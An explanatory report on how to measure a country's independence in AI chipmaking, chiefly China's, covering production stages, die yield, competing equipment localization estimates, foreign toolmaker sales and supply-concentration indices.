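# How to Measure a Country's Independence in AI Hardware

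## What does it mean for a country to make AI chips on its own?

Independence in AI hardware, which governments usually call self-sufficiency, is a country's ability to produce, without help from abroad, the processors that train and run AI models. These processors, called AI accelerators, are packaged chips that contain memory and one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the American market leader, sold about 4.5 million accelerators in 2025, while Huawei, China's leading designer, produced about 800,000.

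No country makes AI chips entirely by itself. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and a Taiwanese company manufactures the dies with Dutch machines that contain German lenses. So two people can give opposite answers about whether a chip is "domestic" and both be right, depending on which steps they count.

### From design to package

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which the company scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, goes through roughly the same stages as any accelerator. Engineers first write a text description of the circuit, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns it into a layout of billions of transistors, simulates the result and checks it for mistakes. The engineers also need a detailed model of the factory's process, because a layout drawn for one factory will not work in another. Huawei, like Nvidia, then sends the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures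 chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is China's most advanced.

A foundry builds a chip's circuit one layer at a time on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with light-sensitive resist, print a pattern, etch the pattern into the film, then clean and measure the wafer. The printing is called lithography and is done by a machine called a scanner. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm logic chip. (The "7 nm" names a process node, a generation of manufacturing, and no longer matches any one dimension.) A foundry therefore needs a steady supply of masks, resists, gases and spare parts as well as the machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select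 Committee on the CCP into sales to China, reports that Chinese firms spent $38 billion in 2024 with five toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

The best scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, which send 193 nm light through a layer of water. The longer wavelength prints coarser lines, so SMIC exposes its finest layers two, three or four times, a technique called multi-patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra exposure also increases the risk of spoiling the wafer.

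Meanwhile, a memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the logic dies. It manufactures DRAM dies in its own factory, then stacks them and wires the layers together vertically, which takes a second set of specialised machines. CXMT is the main Chinese maker. In advanced packaging, the packager sets the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and mounts the whole on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. Testers check the dies before packaging, so that one bad die does not ruin a package of good ones, and then check the finished accelerator. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend.

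Every accelerator needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits how many can be made. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's scarcest part in 2026 is HBM. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point instead to the limited 7 nm-class foundry capacity, which Huawei has to share with domestic rivals.

### Yield, and why big dies fail

Some of what a factory makes does not work. Yield is the share that does, and it applies separately to dies, memory stacks and packages. For dies, the simplest model supposes that defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If there are on average *D* defects per square centimetre and a die has an area of *A* square centimetres, then the chance that the die escapes them all is

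Y = e^(−D × A)

Yield falls exponentially with die area because a die works only if every part of it works. Doubling the area squares the yield, since both halves must work. A design that yields 45% would therefore yield about 20% at twice the size.

Take *D* = 0.2 as an illustration, since foundries rarely publish the real value. The die areas below are approximate.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Dies that fit on a wafer | Working dies |
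|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 (phone processor) | 140 | 76% | 449 | 339 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 45% | 143 | 64 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 26% | 80 | 21 |
| Largest die a scanner can print | 850 | 18% | 60 | 11 |

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor has two of about 400 mm² each. On these numbers, the same wafer gives three times as many working dies at the smaller size, and about 1.8 times as much working silicon. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei shrank the dies, since the company was about to rely more on SMIC.

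Real factories get somewhat better yields on large dies than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare cores so that a die with one broken core can still be sold. A yield figure means little without the die size. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process. If that figure came from a 400 mm² die, the formula implies 0.4 defects per square centimetre. If it came from a 140 mm² phone chip, the formula implies 1.15, and almost no large accelerator dies would work at that defect rate. Because yield falls as dies get larger, a good phone chip is weak evidence that a factory can make accelerators in quantity.

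### Four things people call independence

Whether a country makes AI chips on its own depends on which of four questions is asked. The most common is where the chip is made, which is what customs records use and is easy to answer if you know the factory. The second is who owns the maker, which can give a different answer. For example, SK Hynix, a South Korean company, makes DRAM in the Chinese city of Wuxi, so those chips are Chinese by location and Korean by ownership. The third is who supplies the tools, software, materials and parts. The fourth, and the one that matters in a crisis, is what the country could still make if foreign supply stopped. No record can show this because it has not happened, so it has to be estimated, and that estimate is called a cut-off test.

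Huawei's Kirin 9030, a processor for its Mate 80 phones, shows how widely the answers can differ. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), a TechInsights teardown report, found that the chip was made with SMIC's most advanced process, which does not use EUV lithography. Judged only by its designer and foundry, both Chinese companies, China made the chip on its own.

Supply is more mixed between Chinese and foreign sources. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, found Samsung memory in some of the phones and CXMT memory in others, and an insulating film from the Japanese company Ajinomoto in the package. The design software is evidence of China's independence, because Huawei had already lost access to the Western tools. But the lithography scanners are foreign, and China makes all its advanced chips with ASML machines already installed there, according to the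 technology news site Tom's Hardware.

If foreign supply stopped, SMIC could at first keep printing chips with the scanners it already has. But Fedasiuk and Torres write that these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site, and that China has no replacement ready. SMIC is testing Chinese-made immersion scanners, but the leading one is comparable to a machine ASML designed in 2008 for 32 nm-class chips, and Tom's Hardware estimates that its use below 10 nm is several years away. So China very probably could not keep making the Kirin 9030 on its own over a period of years, even though the chip is Chinese by location and ownership.

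A domestic scanner can still depend on foreign parts. According to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, the projection lenses in China's scanner come from Zeiss, the German company that also supplies ASML. They apparently came through the second-hand market, since Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The same test could be applied to the glass in the lenses and the equipment that polishes it. If it is applied far enough down the supply chain, every country fails, including the Netherlands, since ASML told its shareholders that it would effectively have to stop business without Zeiss. Any measure of independence therefore has to specify how far down the supply chain it goes.

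### Quality, volume and time

"Can China make AI chips?" has no answer until somebody says how good, how many and for how long.

Quality comes first because a country could make 28 nm chips indefinitely and be no closer to a competitive accelerator. Accelerators also differ widely. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which started shipping in 2022. Forecasters therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 converts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. The conversion uses specifications on paper, so it leaves out memory and software, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's real position to be worse than the figure indicates.

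A domestic AI chip industry has to produce chips in volume. SMIC sold 7 nm chips as early as 2022, which showed that it could make them but not that it could make enough for China's AI companies. Volume figures are also easy to misread because some count dies and others count accelerators. Fedasiuk and Torres expect China's scanners to manage Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic dies in 2026, which looks slightly higher than Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascends. But current Ascends have two dies each, so 1.6 million dies is enough for only 800,000 accelerators.

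The answer can reverse depending on how much time has passed since foreign supplies were cut off, which is the factor people most often leave out. A country with full warehouses would look independent for the first few months.

Those warehouses hold a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment, while output per month is a flow. Production figures mix the two. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for one to two million Ascends, and Huawei also used dies that TSMC had made. Its 2025 output came largely from these stocks. Epoch AI divides 2026 output by memory source into 750,000 accelerators with a slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese makers could supply, 240,000 with Chinese HBM, 430,000 with HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025, and 80,000 with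 newly smuggled HBM. Without the foreign memory, the total falls by a third, from 1.5 million to 990,000, and the stockpile will be gone in 2027.

A lithography scanner is hard to classify because it can be stockpiled but also produces a continuing flow of chips. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC reportedly hold enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to TNW. Those machines could keep working for a long time, but only with servicing and spare parts. Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of ASML, has said the company can service most of its tools in China, but not with American-made parts.

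Here, independence means output of a stated quality and volume that a country can sustain over a stated period without foreign inputs. Foreign machines already in place count as a stock, which wears out. New machines, parts, materials and service visits from abroad count as inputs, so the definition excludes them. The existing stock matters a great deal over six months but hardly at all over ten years.

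Published estimates seldom fully meet this definition. Epoch AI's domestic-only case, in which Huawei's output stays around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, comes closer than most. It excludes foreign HBM but is too generous because it lets factories keep their foreign scanners and, implicitly, the servicing. It also leaves out accelerators with non-HBM memory, which China could probably supply itself, and this makes it too strict. Neither choice is a mistake, but the 1% figure therefore estimates something narrower than what China could produce alone.

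### Who needs the number, and why so much of the evidence is Chinese

Export-control officials need a measure of independence to decide what is worth restricting. Banning the sale of something the buyer can already make costs the seller money and achieves little. In April 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would stop ASML from selling new immersion scanners to China and from servicing those already there. Whether that would severely disrupt Chinese production or only hinder it slightly depends on how long the machines keep working without servicing. Industry insiders cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* said the effect of the rule that the US Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026 will depend partly on whether Chinese manufacturers have enough capacity. Controls can also change how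 independent a country is. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, argued in the Financial Times that restrictions could speed up China's progress by pushing its factories to work with local toolmakers.

For forecasters, the choice of which inputs to allow can matter more than any technical detail. Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. With additional smuggled HBM equal to ten times the domestic supply, an amount Epoch AI considers implausibly large, the projection rises to about 11 million. Analysts also need a fixed standard for judging announcements. The Information's July 2026 headline, *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, did not specify how finely the machines print, how many would be made, or whose parts they contain. Some critical parts still come from Japan, according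 to Tom's Hardware.

Most of the evidence is about China because the United States has spent years trying to cut it off from advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A timeline by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, runs from the May 2020 US rule that stopped companies from using US technology to supply Huawei, through wider controls on chips and equipment, to the 7 nm phone chip that Huawei and SMIC released in 2023 despite those controls. These events prompted teardown firms to buy the phones and Congress to obtain sales data from the toolmakers. Outsiders can also check China's progress against targets it set in 2015, which included domestic immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030.

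The sources of all this evidence have interests that affect what they report. Fedasiuk and Torres and the House committee were arguing for tighter controls, an argument that requires Chinese dependence to be real and still exploitable. Chinese companies under sanctions have good reason to hide a foreign supplier, and Chinese toolmakers looking for customers have an incentive to describe a prototype as a product.

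## What do the published self-sufficiency percentages count?

The most quoted percentage for China's independence in chipmaking is a localization rate, the share of some input that domestic firms supply. For equipment, the input is normally a year's spending on machines. Two figures for 2025 dominate the discussion. The China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA), a trade body, put the rate at 35%, according to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). The French market research firm Yole put it at 23.2% in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026). In a market of about $50 billion, the difference is nearly $6 billion.

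### Five estimates for one year

Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) puts the total market at $46.7 billion, so a self-sufficiency rate of 23.2% means about $10.8 billion of Chinese equipment. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm Bernstein, adds $39.2 billion of imports to $11 billion of Chinese toolmakers' revenue and arrives at 21%. This estimate covers only the machines that process wafers, so it leaves out most packaging and testing equipment.

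Zhou and Li's *半导体设备2025年报&2026年一季报总结* (2026), a review of Chinese toolmakers' accounts for the broker Soochow Securities, compares the revenue of the main Chinese firms with total equipment sales in China. Its chart gives 24% for 2025, but its summary gives 22%. The usual source for total sales is the trade association SEMI (2026), which put spending in China at $49.3 billion, almost unchanged from 2024. SEMI and its Japanese counterpart compile the figure from monthly reports by more than 95 toolmakers, according to SEAJ's *2025年の世界半導体製造装置販売額は前年比15％増の1,351億ドル* (2026). A second estimate of 35% comes from the accounting firm Deloitte's Chinese arm, whose total of $55.9 billion appears in Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026).

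| Estimate for 2025 | Rate | Total market | Chinese sales implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIA, reported by TrendForce | 35% | not stated | $17.3bn if the total is SEMI's |
| Deloitte, reported by Financial News | 35% | $55.9bn | $19.6bn |
| Zhou and Li | 24% | $49.3bn (SEMI) | $11.8bn |
| Yole Group | 23.2% | $46.7bn | $10.8bn |
| Lin and colleagues | 21% | about $50bn | $11bn |

The totals differ by at most a fifth, and a larger total lowers the rate, so this difference cannot explain the gap. The estimates must differ in how much Chinese equipment they count.

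### What could turn 23% into 35%?

Reports describe the same 35% as three different quantities, some of which can be ruled out. Li and Gao, in *China lifts semiconductor equipment localization to 35%*, and van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, call it the share of equipment used. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, calls it the share of tools installed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats it as a market share in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

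Taken literally, "installed" means every machine in the factories, a stock that changes slowly. According to Lin and colleagues, factories in China bought about $180 billion of wafer equipment from 2017 to 2024 and another $50 billion in 2025. To raise the Chinese share of that stock from 25% to 35% in one year, 71% of the 2025 purchases would have had to be Chinese, and no estimate comes close to that. Adding up the team's yearly rates suggests that Chinese firms supplied only about 13% of the equipment the factories have bought since 2017. That 13% is a better starting point than 35% for estimating what would keep running after a cut-off.

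Foreign-owned factories are another possible explanation. SEMI's total covers spending at all plants in China, including those owned by Samsung and SK Hynix. Leaving out foreign-owned plants would raise the rate. But to raise Yole's 23.2% to 35%, those plants would have to account for $16 billion, a third of all spending, and buy no Chinese machines. That is very unlikely. Washington announced in August 2025 that it would license American tools for Samsung's, SK Hynix's and Intel's former plants only to maintain existing operations, according to Zhou and Li.

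A longer list of companies gives a closer estimate. Zhou and Li count 14 listed toolmakers, with combined 2025 revenue of 90 billion yuan ($12.5 billion). The list omits SMEE, which makes lithography machines, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker with ties to Huawei. *面向"十五五"的半导体装备的挑战与机遇*, a 2025 review by Ye, Zhu and colleagues in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, puts the 2024 sales of all Chinese toolmakers at 85.3 billion yuan. That is 24% of SEMI's total for 2024, almost the same as CSIA's 25%. If the whole group grew by 35% in 2025, as the 14 listed firms did, its sales reached about $16 billion, or 32% of SEMI's total.

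So CSIA may have divided the revenue of every Chinese toolmaker by SEMI's total. That would overstate the rate, because company revenue includes exports and, for some firms, solar or display equipment. It would also overstate the rate if SEMI's total leaves out some of the smaller Chinese firms. Adding the $16 billion to the $39.2 billion of imports gives a larger total than SEMI's and a rate of 29%.

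The percentage also depends on whether it counts revenue or orders. Chinese toolmakers usually book revenue about a year after receiving an order, and Lin and colleagues expect $15 billion of domestic revenue in 2026, largely from orders that factories placed in 2025. Counting orders would put the 2025 rate at about 28%.

The last possibility is that CSIA counted machines instead of money. If the average Chinese machine cost 56% as much as the average foreign one, 23.2% of the spending would buy 35% of the machines. That price difference is plausible because the foreign machines include ASML's scanners, which are among the most expensive in any chip factory. Chinese firms have also been cutting prices to win orders. The gross margin of the 14 listed firms fell by 3.5 percentage points in 2025, to 41.8%.

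### The lithography test

A national self-sufficiency rate for chipmaking equipment is an average of the rates for each type of equipment, weighted by spending. If lithography takes a quarter of equipment spending and almost none of it goes to Chinese firms, an overall rate of 35% would require Chinese firms to receive about 47% (35 ÷ 0.75) of spending on all other equipment.

Lithography's actual share is a little smaller. Zhou and Li put it at 21% of spending on wafer-processing machines, against 23% for deposition, 21% for etching and 11% for metrology and inspection (measuring wafers and looking for defects). ASML's revenue gives a similar figure. Ye and colleagues put the company's 2024 revenue at more than $30 billion, and 36% of it came from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. That is about $11 billion, or 22% of SEMI's total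 for the year, though ASML's revenue includes servicing. With lithography at 21%, the rate needed for the other machines is 44%.

| Tool type | Share of spending | Reported alongside the 35% | Yole Group | Lin and colleagues | Zhou and Li, largest firms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | 21% | over 40% | over 30% | 31% | 27% |
| Deposition | 23% | over 40% | over 30% | 27% | 27% |
| Metrology and inspection | 11% | 25% | about 12% | 10% | not given for 2025 |
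| Lithography | 21% | 18% | under 5% | low single digits | not given |

Yole's figures are roughly consistent, since an overall rate of 23.2% requires only about 29% outside lithography. The figures reported alongside the 35% are harder to reconcile with it. If the rate is 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for metrology and zero for lithography, the remaining quarter of spending, on cleaning, polishing, heating, ion implantation and so on, would have to be about 61% Chinese for the overall rate to reach 35%. Zhou and Li put cleaning at 50–60%, polishing and heat treatment at 30–40%, ion implantation under 20%, and the machines that coat and develop resist under 10%. The 35% therefore depends on etching and deposition being well above 40%, or on the surprising 18% for lithography.

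That 18% cannot be a share of spending. Zhou and Li estimate the Chinese lithography market at 82 billion yuan, so 18% would mean nearly 15 billion yuan of domestic machines in a year. Public procurement records for 2025 show that state-affiliated buyers ordered about 850 million yuan of domestic lithography machines and parts, or 1% of the market. The records do not cover every buyer, but they would have to omit more than nine-tenths of domestic sales for the true share to reach 18%. Yole's explanation is that Chinese lithography firms still concentrate on machines for advanced packaging. These print much coarser patterns and cost far less than the scanners that make logic dies, so they would raise a count of machines much more than a total of spending.

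The etching rate fails the same check. Zhou and Li report that in 2025 Naura, China's largest toolmaker, sold 10.7 billion yuan of etching tools and AMEC, its main rival in etching, sold 9.8 billion, together 27% of a 76.5 billion yuan market. Lin and colleagues estimate that these two companies make about 95% of Chinese dry-etch sales, so including the other Chinese firms would raise the rate to about 28%. The same Soochow review lists etching at 55–65% in a different table, which would require the two companies to have sold roughly twice as much as they did. Those percentages may be based on machine counts or cover only mature production lines, but they cannot be shares of 2025 spending.

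Based on these checks, the best estimate is that Chinese toolmakers received 21–25% of 2025 spending, or possibly 29% if unlisted firms are large. The 35% figure is probably either a share of machines, not spending, or the result of dividing a broad measure of revenue by a narrower total. Outsiders can't tell which until CSIA publishes its method.

### What foreign toolmakers sold

Foreign companies' accounts provide a check that doesn't rely on Chinese figures. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had nearly $19 billion of sales in China in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware. Five Japanese toolmakers had sales there of ¥1.47 trillion ($9.1 billion) in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). ASML earned 29.1% of its 2025 revenue in China, which is at least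 $9 billion if its total revenue was no lower than in 2024.

These nine companies therefore sold about $37 billion, close to the $39.2 billion of imports that Lin and colleagues use and the $38 billion that the House Select Committee on the CCP found for 2024. With imports at that level, Chinese firms would need about $21 billion in sales to reach a 35% rate, far more than the listed firms' $12.5 billion. This check is approximate because the financial years do not line up and company revenue includes servicing and parts, which customs records only partly cover.

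Customs records are also misleading about where the machines come from. China recorded only about $2 billion of chipmaking equipment imports directly from the United States in 2025, compared with $5.7 billion from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. All three American companies have built up factories in those two countries.

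The sales also show that buying fewer American tools does not always mean buying more Chinese ones. Between 2018 and 2024, Tokyo Electron's revenue in China grew by 25% a year, compared with 12% for Applied Materials and 15% for Lam. Lin and colleagues conclude that Chinese factories' priority was to "de-Americanize rather than fully localize". In 2025, however, Lam's China sales rose by 36%, mostly because advanced logic factories buy more of its etching tools, while Tokyo Electron's fell by 20%.

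Foreign sales affect the localization rate even when Chinese toolmakers sell as much as expected. An earlier edition of the Bernstein estimate forecast that they would sell $10 billion of tools in 2025, for a rate of 28%. Chinese toolmakers sold $11 billion, but the rate was only 21%. Factories had kept buying foreign machines, so the market reached $50 billion instead of the forecast $35 billion. Lin and colleagues think some of those imports went into storage. When the stockpiling ends, the rate will rise even if Chinese firms sell no more than before. A complete ban on foreign sales would raise it to 100% immediately, however few chips the factories could then make.

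### Shares of the world market

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) instead measures the share of worldwide sales of each type of tool that goes to each country's companies. In its figures for 2019 to 2024, Chinese firms gained most in polishing (up 8 percentage points), etching and cleaning (from under 3% to almost 9%) and deposition (from 2% to 7%). In dry etching alone they reached 11%, while American firms still had 59%. In atomic layer deposition, which lays down films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips, the Chinese share was under 1%. Shares in lithography hardly changed. Dutch firms had 79% of the lithography market and Japanese firms 17%. SMEE had 4% of the market for i-line machines, an old type used for mature chips.

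CSET's data come from revenue that companies report to TechInsights, which fills gaps with public information and modelling. The data record the seller's nationality but not where each sale took place, so they cannot give a localization rate directly. The rate can still be estimated, because Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home and China made up 42% of world equipment spending in 2024. Dividing Chinese firms' 7% share of world deposition equipment sales by 0.42 gives about 17%, close to the 17.5% that Zhou and Li calculate for 2024 from the accounts of Naura and Piotech, a deposition specialist. This agreement is good evidence for the lower set of estimates.

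A supplier's nationality can also be misleading. CSET counts Mattson Technology as Chinese because a Beijing state-backed investor bought it in 2016, although Mattson is based in the United States. Mattson is the main reason China is tied for first place in dry stripping (the removal of leftover resist), with 35% of the world market. Many Chinese-brand machines also contain foreign components.

### When half the tools must be Chinese

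Since 2025 the Chinese government has also used these percentages to decide whether chipmakers can add capacity. Applicants must show through procurement tenders that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese, according to three people cited in Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The government has not published the rule. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the requirement for advanced lines, where Chinese tools are not fully available. They apply it most strictly to mature lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools*. A later report put the target for mature processes at about 70% by 2027.

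The rule has probably made Chinese equipment better. One of Reuters' sources said that it forced Naura to improve its etching tools quickly, and Naura is now testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line. A former Naura employee said that before 2023, factories such as SMIC preferred American equipment and gave Chinese firms little chance.

But a percentage that decides whether a factory gets built is no longer a neutral measurement, because applicants would prefer whichever way of counting gives the higher figure. Reuters' sources did not explain whether half means half the machines or half the money. If it means machines, a line could pass with dozens of Chinese furnaces and cleaning tools while most of its budget went to foreign scanners and etchers. The rule also favours mature factories, where the threshold is easy to reach, and more mature factories raise the national average. CSIA was reporting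 against an official target of 30% for 2025, which its figure beat.

Ye and colleagues report that more than five Chinese companies now compete in almost every type of equipment that China can already make, and that some of them win orders mainly from each other. Replacing one Chinese supplier with another leaves the self-sufficiency rate unchanged. Ye and colleagues argue that this competition takes money from research on the machines that are difficult to make.

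### Who sells China's AI chips

TrendForce projects that the domestic share of China's AI chip market will reach 50% in 2026, according to CSIS. This share is based on the nationality of the company that sells the chip, so a Huawei Ascend counts as fully domestic even if it contains foreign HBM or logic dies from TSMC.

The projected share also depends on whether it is measured in money, chips or computing power. These measures can give very different results because Huawei's accelerators are weaker than Nvidia's. Like the equipment rate, the share also changes with imports. Beijing is discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200 and reportedly plans to cap the number of advanced AI chips that Chinese firms may import. If domestic and foreign sellers each had half the market and the government halved imports, the domestic share would rise to two-thirds even if Chinese chipmakers sold no more chips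 than before.

CSIS estimates that domestic products made up about 30% of China's consumption of chips of all kinds in 2025, far below the government's target of 70%. This share is easy to confuse with the 30% target for equipment.

### Two readings of the rise

Chinese toolmakers have grown fast. Yole's rate rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025, and Naura climbed from eighth to fifth among the world's toolmakers between 2022 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). The dispute is about what caused the growth and how much it matters.

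CSIS attributes the rise mainly to the export controls. It argues that, despite years of subsidies, Chinese tools had only 10–15% of the home market because factories did not want them, and that the controls gave factories a reason to buy. The former Naura employee's account supports this explanation, and the timing partly supports it. In Zhou and Li's series, the rate jumped from 12% in 2021 to 19% in 2022, stayed near 20% for two years and then rose to 24%. Because revenue follows orders by about a year, most of the 2022 jump came from orders that factories placed before the broad American controls of October 2022. The earlier restrictions on Huawei may have prompted some of those orders, but China's factory-building boom may have as well. The controls probably sped up a trend that had already begun.

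The other reading is that the average hides the layers that matter. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) places the remaining gap in lithography, high-end metrology and the most advanced processes. CSIS partly concedes this, since it thinks the recent gains probably come from mature production. Naura supplies more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines, but AI accelerators are made on the 7 nm-class lines that the 50% rule partly exempts. Making a chip requires every process step, so a high domestic share in furnaces cannot make up for the lack of a domestic lithography scanner.

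South Korea's domestic equipment rate is only about 20%, according to Financial News, yet its companies lead the world in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they can buy the foreign machines they need. The localization rate therefore doesn't measure how good a country's chips are or what it could make alone. Lin and colleagues expect China's rate to reach 43% in 2028. If lithography still takes 21% of equipment spending then, Chinese firms could reach that rate by supplying 54% of all other equipment, without selling any lithography scanners.

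## What do trade and concentration indices show, and what do they miss?

A localization rate measures dependence by how much local firms supply. Trade economists usually look instead at how much of a product comes from abroad, how many suppliers provide it, and which imports a country could not replace. They use four main kinds of index, which can give conflicting results for the same country.

### Four indices for an invented country

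Suppose a country's chip factories sell $500 million of chips a year and spend $100 million on resist, the light-sensitive coating that scanners print on. They buy $40 million of it from domestic makers, $30 million from country A, $18 million from country B and $12 million from country C.

The import share is imports divided by total use, or 60% here. Many published figures are instead one country's share of the imports, which is 50% for A.

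The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how concentrated the suppliers are. It is the sum of their squared percentage shares, so a single supplier scores 10,000 and four equal ones score 2,500. For the three foreign countries it is

50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. Counting the domestic makers as a fourth supplier changes the shares to 40, 30, 18 and 12% and lowers the index to 2,968. Some trade analysts treat 3,000 as the start of high dependence, so by that threshold the country is highly dependent only if domestic makers are left out.

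Foreign input reliance comes from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The direct version includes only what the chip factories import themselves, $60 million, or 12 cents per dollar of chips. The traced version adds the imports of their domestic suppliers. If domestic resist makers spend 75 cents of each dollar of sales on foreign ingredients, then the $40 million of domestic resist contains $30 million of imports, and reliance rises to 18 cents. Those suppliers have suppliers too, so economists add up the whole series:

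m + mD + mD² + … = m(I − D)⁻¹

Here *m* lists each industry's direct imports per dollar of output, *D* is the table of what domestic industries buy from each other, and *I* is the identity matrix. In the example, the first term is 12 cents, the second is 6 cents, and the rest are zero.

An expert list records which imports engineers think the factories could not replace within, say, two years. Suppose they name one resist for the finest layers, which only country C makes and which costs $2 million a year. Country C could then stop the importing country's advanced production by withholding a product that accounts for 2% of the spending. The $30 million from country A may be ordinary resist that domestic makers could supply within months.

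### Concentration at each production step

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the HHI of world supply for each layer of the AI industry, using figures available in July 2026. The index is about 1,150 for the use of AI models and 1,410 for cloud computing, both below 1,800, the level above which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated. It is much higher for hardware. The last column below groups the same shares by the country where suppliers are based.

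| Step | Largest share | HHI by company | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 | about 5,500 |
| High-bandwidth memory | one firm, 57% | 4,174 | about 6,700 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| EUV scanners | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic manufacturing | Taiwan, 92% | not available | at least 8,464 |
| Gallium (primary, low purity) | China, 99% | not available | 9,804 |

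Supply can be much more concentrated by country than by company. Company shares of 57, 22 and 21% reproduce the score for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but two of the three makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean and together hold about 79%. For design software, shares of 31, 30 and 13% fit both published figures, which makes it the least concentrated step in the table by company. However, all three firms are based in the United States, although Siemens of Germany owns one of them, so the US government can restrict almost three-quarters of the supply. The difference is even larger for AI models, where Akimitsu finds an index near 500 by developer and above 5,500 by country.

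Akimitsu squares only the shares of named suppliers and ignores the small remainder, so each value is a lower bound. This hardly matters for packaging, where the score would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 even if one company held the other 10%. The market definition matters far more. The packaging figure covers CoWoS, TSMC's own packaging technology, so TSMC's share is high almost by definition. A market that included every equivalent technology would probably score lower.

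Buyers can sometimes work around one of these steps even when it has a high score. EUV lithography scores 10,000, yet SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips without it. Akimitsu therefore goes too far in arguing that a high score reveals a genuine bottleneck because buyers cannot work around the step.

World shares can also describe one country's position poorly, because a supplier with almost none of the world market can still matter a lot to that country. In Akimitsu's data, SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron hold the entire HBM market, which leaves China's share at about zero. Yet Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the 2026 Ascend chips that use HBM contain Chinese HBM.

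Concentration also does not determine how much damage a supplier can do. Akimitsu separates a price rise from a loss of supply. A small price rise affects a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium were 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold increase in its price would add only 0.9%, but without gallium the factory could not make the chip. Indices weighted by money therefore tend to miss cheap but essential materials. China has already restricted gallium, requiring export licenses from 2023 and banning sales to the United States in 2024.

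### Dependence in customs records

*China's U.S. Import Dependence Is Narrowing Unevenly* (2026), a Caixin commentary co-written by Byron McKinney of Dow Jones, applies the HHI to China's imports. Goods are classified by shared customs codes, in which more digits mean a narrower category. In 2025, 48.3% of the two-digit categories of China's imports scored above 3,000, as did 62% of the six-digit categories of goods that China buys from the United States. The two percentages cover different sets of goods, but narrower categories usually score higher because fewer countries make any one item.

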